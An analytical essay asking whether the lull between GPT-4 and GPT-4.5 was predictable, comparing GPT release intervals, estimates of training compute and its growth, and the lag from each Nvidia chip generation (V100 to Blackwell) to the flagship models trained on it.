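# Was the lull after GPT-4 to be expected? GPT release intervals and chip cycles as a base rate

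## GPT generations, chip generations and the lull after GPT-4

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing and can then answer questions, draft documents and write code. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released it in March 2023. Each earlier whole-number model in the series had taken far more computation to train than its predecessor, and many people expected the next jump to follow quickly. OpenAI's next clearly larger model, GPT-4.5, didn't come out until 27 February 2025, nearly two years later. In the meantime, OpenAI released smaller, cheaper relatives of GPT-4 and, from September 2024, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

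In June 2024, Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that some people thought AI had stagnated since GPT-4. They broadly agreed, and thought the only reason was that nobody had yet managed to put much more computation into a single model.

People still disagreed about the returns from scaling after GPT-4.5. A day after its release, Axios, in *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), wrote of "diminishing returns" from making models ever bigger. In an interview that Kantrowitz (2025) published as *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Chen was asked whether returns had begun to tail off and replied, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He had a product to launch that day, so his word alone can't settle the question. OpenAI has continued to scale up since then. According to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经,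 in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), the company used more than 100,000 chips to pretrain GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026.

### Training compute

AI developers count the work of training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second (FLOP/s). A model's training compute is the total for its final training run, without the experiments and failed runs along the way. Four quantities give it:

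training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed actually used × seconds of training

The chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic that AI needs, and most of those discussed here come from Nvidia. The formula includes utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed actually used, because the rated speed is a peak. In a real run, chips wait for memory and for one another, and some of them break. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research organisation's database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as the usual range for large runs.

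The same guide gives a worked example for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI published in 2020. Training it took about 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, so at an assumed utilization of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

GPT-4 needed over 2,500 times as much. Patel and Nishball say it was trained on about 20,000 A100s, the chip that followed the V100, for 90 to 100 days. At their combined peak of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, those chips would perform about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Patel and Nishball's figure for the actual run is 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilization of a little over 40%.

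That figure is somewhat suspect. Epoch AI had to base its own GPT-4 estimate on secondhand reporting and rates it "speculative", a label for estimates that could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction (at 90% confidence). Statements like "ten times GPT-4" are more reliable when they come from people who trained both models.

Epoch AI uses the rule of thumb that an ordinary language model's training compute is about six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the amount of text it processes in training. A developer with ten times the compute can therefore train a larger model, use more text, or do both.

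Researchers had found that performance improves in a regular way as compute grows. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites work on this link by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, whose results are known as scaling laws. The laws predict test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Before paying for a far larger run, developers can estimate its test loss by training a series of small models, plotting their loss against compute and extending the curve. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI makes such projections from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 was the point at the "next order of magnitude", meaning the next factor of ten.

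The link between lower loss and a more useful model is much less predictable. In a recorded OpenAI discussion of GPT-4.5's training, excerpted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*, one participant says lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Nobody can predict from a loss curve which new abilities will appear or whether customers will care about them. Equal compute also doesn't guarantee equally capable models. Patel and Nishball estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Meta's Llama 3 405B took about as much compute as GPT-4 or more, but say all three failed to reach new capabilities because of inferior designs.

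### Steps in the GPT series and steps in chips

Until GPT-4, a new whole number in the series meant very roughly 100 times more training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A speaker in the OpenAI discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5* calls the "100x increment" a convention. Half a number meant about ten times more. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whose remarks appear in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model into a useful assistant or teach it to reason step by step.

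Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. This broke the naming convention, so model numbers after 2023 are not a guide to size.

Epoch AI broke down the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 and found that each year the chips became about 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Together, those rates give about 3.6-fold growth a year. That is somewhat below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measures for training compute directly, because some models lack a figure for one or more of the three factors. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth (on a logarithmic scale), and the rest comes from more chips and longer runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds a similar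 rate, 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and attributes it mainly to larger supercomputers.

But chip speed jumps when Nvidia releases a new data-center architecture, rather than rising 1.41 times every year. Each architecture is a chip generation: Ampere (the A100), then Hopper (the H100), then Blackwell (the B200 and GB200). Patel and Nishball's cluster totals imply that an H100 is a bit over three times as fast as an A100 when both use 16-bit numbers. Switching the H100 to less precise 8-bit numbers raises that to about six times.

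Chips also have to work together. According to Patel and Nishball, training a model with GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters can take 10.8 terabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Manufacturers therefore use very fast links to join chips into a scale-up system, with eight chips in an H100 server and 72 in a GB200 rack. Developers then network thousands of these systems into a cluster that can train one model.

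In mid-2024 several companies were racing to build clusters of 100,000 H100s. Patel and Nishball calculated that such a cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in about four days, or do around 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about 28 times GPT-4's total. Nearly all of that increase comes from having five times as many chips as GPT-4's cluster, each about six times as fast. People look to chip release dates to explain gaps between models because a new chip generation multiplies the compute available for training, but only once a developer has tens of thousands of the chips installed and networked.

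### Two things called a lull

The narrow lull concerns only OpenAI. From March 2023 to early 2025, the company released no model that had taken much more training compute than GPT-4.

There was also an industry-wide lull in the training compute of the best models, relative to the growth of the largest runs. In September 2025, Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Yet the compute of the very largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, which would be more than fiftyfold over the same period. Both findings can hold because the largest models were often not the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its competitors.

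These lulls did not end together. The wait for a bigger model ended in February 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 came out the same month. But most leading models, including GPT-5, stayed small for months afterwards. A shortage of large clusters might explain why there was no bigger model in 2023, but it is a much weaker explanation for why a developer that had already trained one went back to something smaller.

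The industry-wide finding is also the less certain of the two. A threefold threshold is well within the error margin for GPT-4's estimated compute, and an error in that estimate would shift every comparison.

Models kept improving during both lulls. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of those changes came after February 2025, but OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, took the lead during the lull.

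OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, the much larger GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. The reasoning model also beat GPT-4.5 on hard science questions, 79.7% to 71.4%, but GPT-4.5 did better on a multilingual knowledge test and about three times as well on a set of freelance coding jobs. Extra scale helped, but developers had meanwhile found another way to get some kinds of improvement, through reasoning models, so the lull was in training scale.

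### What should anyone have expected?

Suppose a neighbour is having an extension built. The walls go up, and then work stops for six weeks. The builder may have gone bankrupt, or he may be waiting for the windows. Someone who knows that eight of the last ten extensions in the street paused for five to eight weeks at this stage will not worry much.

That eight in ten is a base rate, meaning how often, or after how long, something has happened in comparable past cases, used as a starting point for a forecast. The ten extensions are the reference class, the cases the forecaster chooses to treat as comparable. The choice matters a good deal. This builder's own earlier jobs are more like the present one, but there may be only three of them. All the silent building sites in the country would make a far larger class, but it would contain many more bankruptcies. The neighbour can also use evidence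 about causes, such as a seven-week delivery quote from the window factory, which would explain the pause.

The obvious reference class for the wait after GPT-4 is the earlier waits between whole-number GPT models. There are three, each longer than the one before. The other thing to consider is the chip schedule, meaning the time from the launch of a new Nvidia generation to the first models that developers train on it. The question is whether someone in March 2023 who knew only the past intervals and the chip schedule would have expected about two years without a much larger model.

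Such a person knows nothing of reasoning models, data shortages or restarted runs. If they would have expected the wait anyway, the wait alone was not evidence that scaling was failing, and a pessimist needs other evidence, such as GPT-4.5's performance. Otherwise, the wait needs some further explanation.

The lull may have been on schedule. Patel and Nishball were close to this view in June 2024, when they observed that OpenAI had only just begun to train its next tier of model.

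Developers may also have had their own reasons not to scale up. Chen told Kantrowitz that the longer gap before GPT-4.5 came partly from OpenAI's work on reasoning, and Epoch AI estimates that developers using the new post-training methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Large models are also expensive to run, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was charging 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. Epoch AI adds that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws favoured smaller models trained on more text than Kaplan and colleagues' had.

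Pessimists say larger training runs were no longer worthwhile because good text was running short and each further tenfold increase in scale cost too much for the improvement it brought. Axios made roughly this argument about pretraining, but noted that most of the industry still expected gains from reasoning.

Those explanations could all be partly true. The last answer is that three past intervals, from years when far less money was going into AI, may be too few to show what anyone should have expected.

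## The intervals between GPT models and the compute each one added

By March 2023 OpenAI had announced four whole-number GPT models, so anyone forecasting the next one had three earlier intervals to go on.

| Model | Announced | Days since previous model | Days since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 | – |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 | – |
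| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 716 | 716 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 161 | 877 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 | 1,269 |

Longterm Wiki, a reference site, has a copy of OpenAI's GPT-1 announcement, dated June 2018. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The software developer Simon Willison quoted the GPT-4 announcement on his blog the day it came out (Willison, 2023), and OpenAI included the date in the name of the first version, gpt-4-0314. The August 2025 date for GPT-5 comes from *GPT-5*, a page in Epoch AI's model database.

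These are announcement dates, and public access sometimes came later. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 at first because it feared misuse. In May 2019 it released a mid-sized version and shared the full model only with selected partners. The rollout of GPT-6 Astra also began with selected customers. Counting from full availability would change some intervals by months, but an announcement is a better sign of when OpenAI had a working model.

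GPT-2 came eight months after GPT-1, GPT-3 came about fifteen months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3. People sometimes say that each generation took two and a half to three years, but only GPT-4 did. That mistake makes the wait after GPT-4 look short, since GPT-4.5 came early if three years is normal. The three gaps average 579 days, which would make GPT-4.5 about four and a half months late, but the gaps vary too much for their average to be a reliable baseline.

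The comparison is also unfair because GPT-4.5 was only a half step in OpenAI's numbering. The growth rate of training compute is a better measure, though it requires estimating each model's compute.

### How much compute each model took

OpenAI published its calculation of GPT-1's training compute. Training ran for 30 days on eight Nvidia chips, each with a peak of 12 trillion FLOP/s, at 33% utilization. That comes to 0.96 petaflop-days, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day.

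GPT-2's training compute is harder to estimate. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 training runs, which puts one run at about 10²¹ FLOP. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives a rough check on this round number. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 10 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads) at about four characters each. Six times the parameters times the tokens is 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for one pass through the text. A total of 10²¹ FLOP would mean about 11 passes, and 2 × 10²¹ about 22. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of passes, so either total is possible.

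The same calculation for GPT-1 gives about 95 passes over its 5 gigabytes of books. That explains why GPT-2 needed only 12 to 24 times the compute, even though it had more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵. In a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it labels the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision", which is milder than the "speculative" rating mentioned earlier.

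Three ways of estimating GPT-4.5's training compute give different results. One starts from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. In its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch didn't give a FLOP total, but multiplying the number of chips by run time, peak speed and utilization gives one. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, close to that of GPT-4's run, the smallest cluster and shortest run would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest and longest 5.7 × 10²⁶. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.7 × 10²⁶. Faster 8-bit arithmetic would raise all three figures.

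The "ten times GPT-4" of Karpathy and Chen gives 2.1 × 10²⁶, comfortably inside that range.

The third estimate, from Epoch AI's list of large models, is much lower, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, or only three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI inferred this number from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute in models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error ran up to a factor of 5.

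That method suits this question poorly because it would underestimate the compute of a very large model with disappointing scores, and whether GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its size is part of the dispute. The low figure is also hard to reconcile with the cluster evidence. Even 40,000 H100s would complete 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 46 days, half the shortest run that Epoch AI thinks likely. A range of 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP seems fair, with ten times GPT-4 as the best single guess.

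Epoch AI also used test scores to estimate the training compute of the models that OpenAI released in between. It estimates 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. For the reasoning models, it assumed that the extra post-training added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the base model, which it took to be GPT-4o or a smaller version of it. By these estimates, none of the models used close to ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

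### Growth per year

GPT-4 took 70 times the compute of GPT-3 and came 1,020 days later. The yearly growth factor is the total increase raised to the power of 365 divided by the number of days. For these two models, that is 70^(365/1,020), or 4.6. At that rate, compute grows tenfold about every 18 months, which is the 33.5 months between them divided by 1.85, the base-10 logarithm of 70.

| Interval | Increase in training compute | Growth per year | Months per factor of ten |
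|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 12× to 24× | 40× to 110× | 6 to 8 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 150× to 300× | 50× to 85× | 6 to 7 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 70× | 4.6× | 18 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10× (5× to 19×) | 3.2× (2.2× to 4.5×) | 24 (18 to 35) |

Growth in compute slowed most after GPT-3, well before the lull, falling from at least 50-fold a year to under 5-fold. The further drop after GPT-4 was small by comparison.

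The early growth in training compute could not have lasted. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a single machine with eight chips, which it called "commodity hardware", and noted that there was plenty of room for more compute and data. According to Epoch AI, language models in general also started far below the largest AI systems of the time. Their training compute grew about 10-fold a year while they caught up, and growth slowed around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's launch. If OpenAI had kept increasing compute even 50-fold a year after GPT-4, its February 2025 model would have needed about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, equivalent to 13 million H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilization.

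So the first two intervals are weak guides to the wait after GPT-4, whatever one thinks of scaling, because OpenAI was moving from one machine to a purpose-built cluster, which it could do only once.

### Against the long-run trend

The growth of large training runs across the whole field is a better yardstick. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended summarizing this growth as 4- to 5-fold a year. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 for notable models of all kinds. It grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 for models among the ten largest at their release, leaving out two game-playing systems that distort the trend, and about 5-fold a year from mid-2020 for the largest language models. The estimate for OpenAI's own top models is also 5-fold, but with a 90% interval from 3 to 10.

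Later updates barely changed these numbers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, as of September 2025, shows the training compute of notable models growing 4.4-fold a year since 2010. An Epoch AI summary in circulation in July 2026 puts the growth for frontier language models at about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

A forecaster in March 2023 would mostly have known this. Epoch AI published an estimate in 2022 that training compute was growing about 4-fold a year. It has also calculated the rate that someone using only models from before GPT-3 would have found, which was 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Even this wide range puts the first model with ten times GPT-4's compute 14 to 24 months after GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 came out after 23.5 months.

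The narrower trend of 4- to 5-fold growth a year is a stricter test. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months at 4-fold a year and about 17 at 5-fold, so the trend put the release of OpenAI's tenfold model, GPT-4.5, between late August and mid-November 2024. It came out at the end of February 2025, roughly three and a half to six months later than that. The trend also implied a model of 3.2 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and GPT-4.5 probably used between two-fifths and two-thirds of that.

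All of this depends on the GPT-4 estimate, the least certain of the large ones, but growth can also be measured directly from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, which came 1,736 days later. The cluster estimate of GPT-4.5's compute doesn't depend on GPT-4's total and takes only its assumed utilization from that run. Its midpoint, 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 900 times GPT-3's compute, or 4.2-fold growth a year. The smallest and largest cluster estimates give 3.6-fold and 4.9-fold. Over the two steps together, OpenAI's training compute therefore grew at about the same rate as the field's.

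Epoch AI's backward check explains part of the apparent slowdown after GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3, 4-fold annual growth would have brought training compute to 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and 5-fold growth to 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 fell between the two, a little above the 4-fold line, so a later model that returned to that line looks like a slowdown when measured from GPT-4.

Meanwhile, the rest of the industry was on the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released the same month as GPT-4.5, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 22 times GPT-4's compute in 23 months, or about 5-fold growth a year.

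If the estimate based on test scores is right, GPT-4.5 used only three times GPT-4's compute and came out 716 days later. That is growth of about 1.8-fold a year, too slow to call normal. But the size of the cluster and the accounts of people who worked on the model both suggest a higher figure, so anyone who thinks the lull was a real break in OpenAI's scaling has to explain why the low one is right.

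### What the name GPT-5 does to the count

If we count only whole-numbered models, however, the wait after GPT-4 was not unusually long. GPT-5 arrived 877 days after GPT-4, compared with 1,020 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

But GPT-5 was probably a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, so its release date doesn't show how long the next step in scale took. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had released it under that name in February 2025, the wait from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been 716 days, with the same computing hardware.

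The convention that each whole-number GPT model used 100 times the compute of the last was always loose. On the figures above, the three steps were 12 to 24 times, 150 to 300 times and 70 times. A reader who still held GPT-5 to the full 100-fold step would have expected it between January and July 2026, because compute growing 4 to 5 times a year takes 34 to 40 months to increase 100-fold. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a hundredfold step every two years would need ten times more capacity each year, which he called unrealistic, but that one every three years might be feasible.

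Much of the disappointment came from expecting a far faster pace. According to Epoch AI, many people thought a model called GPT-5 might appear as early as November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. A hundredfold increase in compute over eight months is a rate of 1,000-fold a year, more than ten times the fastest likely rate between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

People who count GPT-4.5 as the end of the wait after GPT-4 tend to forget GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained about a year before it announced GPT-4, as a test run for the new system. If GPT-4.5 counts, then GPT-3.5 ended the wait after GPT-3, and that wait was much shorter than 1,020 days.

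### Counting from the end of training

A model's release comes after months of testing and polishing, which companies can lengthen or shorten for commercial reasons. The end of training is a better indicator of when a larger model became possible.

OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card, the safety document it issued with the model, that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022", seven months before release. OpenAI spent six of those months adjusting the model's behaviour.

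According to Epoch AI's spending analysis, GPT-4.5's training run likely began in May 2024 and ended in September. The length of the run is uncertain, so the end date could easily be off by a month or two.

The date GPT-3 finished training does not seem to be public. It must have been before 28 May 2020, and if OpenAI waited as long to release GPT-3 after training as it did with GPT-4, it was in October 2019. That puts the time between the end of GPT-3's training and the end of GPT-4's at 27 to 34 months, compared with 25 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

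Measured from the end of one training run to the end of the next, compute grew tenfold in the 25 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. That is 3-fold a year, down from somewhere between 4.5-fold and 6.6-fold a year in the step before. On the field's trend, a tenfold larger run would have finished between late January and April 2024, so OpenAI was five to eight months late. The delay looks a little shorter by release date because GPT-4.5 came out about five months after its training ended, compared with about seven for GPT-4.

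The half steps look much more alike. GPT-3.5's training came roughly 22 to 29 months after GPT-3's ended, a range that includes the 25 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. OpenAI didn't say how large GPT-3.5 was when it described the test run, so this comparison relies on the models' names as much as on their compute.

GPT-4.5's training run took only about four of the 25 months. For the other 21, OpenAI was not training a much larger model that it later released, so most of the wait came before training started. The interval before GPT-4 included a similar stretch of preparation. OpenAI says it spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and GPT-3.5 was the first test of the new system.

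## How long a new chip takes to become a trained model

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Two months later, manufacturers shipped the first systems built around Nvidia's H100, the chip OpenAI later used to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI started that larger training run about 19 months after those shipments.

With every chip generation, there is a delay before developers release a flagship, their most ambitious model, trained on the new chip. After Nvidia announces the chip, server makers have to ship it in volume, and a developer has to assemble a large enough cluster and train the model. If the delay after the H100 was typical, hardware explains a good part of the wait after GPT-4.

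### From announcement to flagship

Nvidia (2017) announced the V100 on 10 May 2017. In July, it gave the first 15 to researchers at a conference in Honolulu. In *NVIDIA Releases First V100 GPUs into the Wild*, Feldman (2017) expected wider availability by the end of September. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took two weeks. OpenAI would have needed about 4,000 to 6,600 V100s at 30 to 50% utilization to do the run's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in that time.

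Nvidia (2020) announced the A100 on 14 May 2020, when the chip was already in full production and shipping to customers. GPT-4 took about three months to train, so its cluster must have been ready by about May 2022.

The H100 took longer to reach customers. Nvidia announced it on 22 March 2022 and promised it for the third quarter (release reprinted in insideHPC, *NVIDIA Announces DGX H100 ‘AI Infrastructure’ Systems*, 2022). Smith (2022) reported in *NVIDIA* that the chip would miss that date, and that other manufacturers would ship the first systems in October, followed by Nvidia's own servers in early 2023. On 21 March 2023, a week after GPT-4 came out, Nvidia (2023) announced that Oracle's cloud service had H100s in "limited availability" and named OpenAI among the companies that would use the chip.

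Nvidia (2024) announced Blackwell on 18 March 2024, and the chips came out that December. The table gives the lags. The start of a training run is the latest date its cluster could have been ready. GPT-3's start date is a range because OpenAI didn't publish it.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 10 May 2017 | 14 May 2020 | 22 March 2022 | 18 March 2024 |
| First volume shipments | July to September 2017 | May 2020 | October 2022 | December 2024 |
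| Flagship run starts | October 2019 to May 2020 | May 2022 | May 2024 | after August 2025 |
| Flagship release | GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | after August 2025 |
| Shipments to start of run | 26 to 33 months | 24 months | 19 months | over 8 months |
| Announcement to release | 37 months | 34 months | 35 months | over 17 months |

People often say that a flagship run starts about two years after a chip first ships. That fits the A100 and is a little long for the H100. The V100's lag was longer, but it is probably a poor guide to how fast anyone could have built a cluster, because OpenAI had no use yet for thousands of chips. It trained GPT-1 on eight chips a year after the V100 was announced.

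The time from a chip's announcement to the release of its flagship model has been 1,114, 1,034 and 1,073 days, which is much steadier than the intervals between the whole-number GPT models, which range from 248 to 1,020 days. In March 2023, someone who added the first two lags to the H100's announcement date would have expected the next flagship between 19 January and 9 April 2025, and GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025.

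The method is too weak to expect so close a match, since it rests on two past cases, one of them the doubtful V100 case, and other starting points are also reasonable. Counting from first shipments, it took about 33 months to get from the V100 to a released flagship model and about 34 months from the A100, which points to July or August 2025 for the H100. By that measure GPT-4.5 was about five months early. OpenAI was not late by either count, though it was three and a half to six months late by the trend in training compute.

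Smaller models appear on a new chip much sooner. In Epoch AI's data on notable models, the first V100 model dates from about January 2018, 9 months after the chip was announced. The first A100 model came in April 2021, 11 months after the announcement, and the first H100 model in November 2023, 20 months after. So software support can't be the main reason that flagships take three years, because teams with smaller clusters had the chips working long before. Even small models were slow to appear on the H100, which fits the scarcity of 2023, when Nvidia wrote of "surging demand".

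Developers also keep training very large models on old chips for years. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest when published. For the five designs it could assess from the V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Nvidia now releases a new architecture about every two years, so at any given time developers are usually training very large models on two generations of chips.

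Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, on a separate schedule from Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's data, the first notable models trained on the third TPU version date from December 2018, and those on the fourth from November 2021. The fourth version thus came into use seven months after the A100 and two years before the H100. Waiting for Nvidia's chips therefore wasn't what held Google back in 2023 and 2024.

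### Nvidia's calendar and Blackwell's delays

Nvidia announced the four chips about 36, 22 and 24 months apart, which looks like a sharp speed-up after the A100. The gaps between first shipments shrank more gradually, from about 33 months to 29 and then 26. The A100 was already shipping when Nvidia announced it, but the H100 took another seven months to ship and Blackwell nearly nine.

In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised a new data-centre chip every year. In practice, every other year's chip has been an upgrade to the existing architecture. After the first Blackwell chips, TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs* listed a more powerful Blackwell for later in 2025 and a next-generation chip for 2026. Nvidia set production shipments of Rubin, the next generation, for autumn 2026, nearly two years after Blackwell's. Clusters therefore improve more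 slowly than they would with a new generation every year.

Blackwell also had production problems. In spring 2024 Huang said it would start shipping in the second quarter, according to Quartz. By early August there were reports of a delay of three months or more, and the trade magazine CRN, in *Nvidia*, attributed it to technical problems with the design. Fortune (2024) reported on 28 August that Nvidia had changed the chip's mask "to improve production yield". A mask is the template that a factory uses to print circuits onto silicon, and yield is the share of printed chips that work. Huang said the chip needed no functional changes.

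Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company had sent customers Blackwell samples in its second fiscal quarter and would begin volume production in its fourth, The Next Platform reported in *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. Blackwell arrived about half a year after Huang's spring date, but within the official target of the second half of 2024.

Production grew quickly once it started. Kress had forecast "several billion dollars" of Blackwell sales for the quarter ending 26 January 2025, and Nvidia sold $11 billion. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives a price of $3.1 million for a 72-chip GB200 rack sold to a large cloud company. At that price, $11 billion would buy about 255,000 chips, shared among all of Nvidia's customers.

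But on 20 August 2025, more than eight months after the release, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, and that even the most advanced operators couldn't. They blamed immature software and the copper backplane, the cables that join the 72 chips in a rack. The backplane remained unreliable even after extensive burn-in, a period of heavy use meant to expose faulty parts, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. Patel and Nishball still thought the ramp-up was only slightly slower than for earlier chips, and expected much better software by the end of the year.

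None of this delayed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained on H100s before anyone had Blackwells in volume. But Blackwell's problems could help explain why the leading models stayed small through much of 2025.

### How much of each step comes from the chip

The figures below for the size of three successive training clusters come from *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. Speeds are for 16-bit numbers. The Blackwell row describes the cluster OpenAI planned to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026.

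| Cluster | Chips | FLOP/s per chip | Total FLOP/s | Gain per chip | Gain in number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022 (GPT-4) | 24,000 | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – | – |
| H100, 2024 (GPT-4.5) | 100,000 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.3× | 4.2× |
| Blackwell, 2026 | 400,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²¹ | 2.5× | 4× |

The cluster became about 14 times as fast in the first step and 10 times as fast in the second. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for 46% of the first step and 40% of the second, and buying more chips accounts for the rest. If developers use 40% of the rated speed and train for three and a half months, as Nesov assumes, the three clusters would do about 2.6 × 10²⁵, 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. He rounds the first two down to 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, and his total for Abilene is a little higher because he allows for up to 500,000 chips there.

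The number of chips is the least certain part of this arithmetic. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 was 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and Nesov's figure is at the top of it. With 40,000, the cluster would be only 5.6 times as fast as GPT-4's, and faster chips would account for 70% of the gain. The number for Abilene is also uncertain. A 2025 entry in Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers has 300,000 chips planned there for 2026, which would make the second step a 7.5-fold increase.

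Nesov's clusters grow about 3.55-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI supercomputers have grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year since 2019. A tenfold increase takes about 22 months at Nesov's rate and 30 at Epoch AI's. Training compute has grown faster than the supercomputers because runs have also become longer. Multiplying the 2.5-fold growth in supercomputers by Epoch AI's 1.53-fold annual growth in run length gives 3.8-fold a year, close to the 4- to 5-fold trend in training compute.

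The gain per chip also depends on the number format. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's theoretical speed, but in Patel and Nishball's benchmark it made training only about 1.5 times as fast. The benchmark trained a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s, which reached 54% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers and 39.5% of the doubled peak with 8-bit ones.

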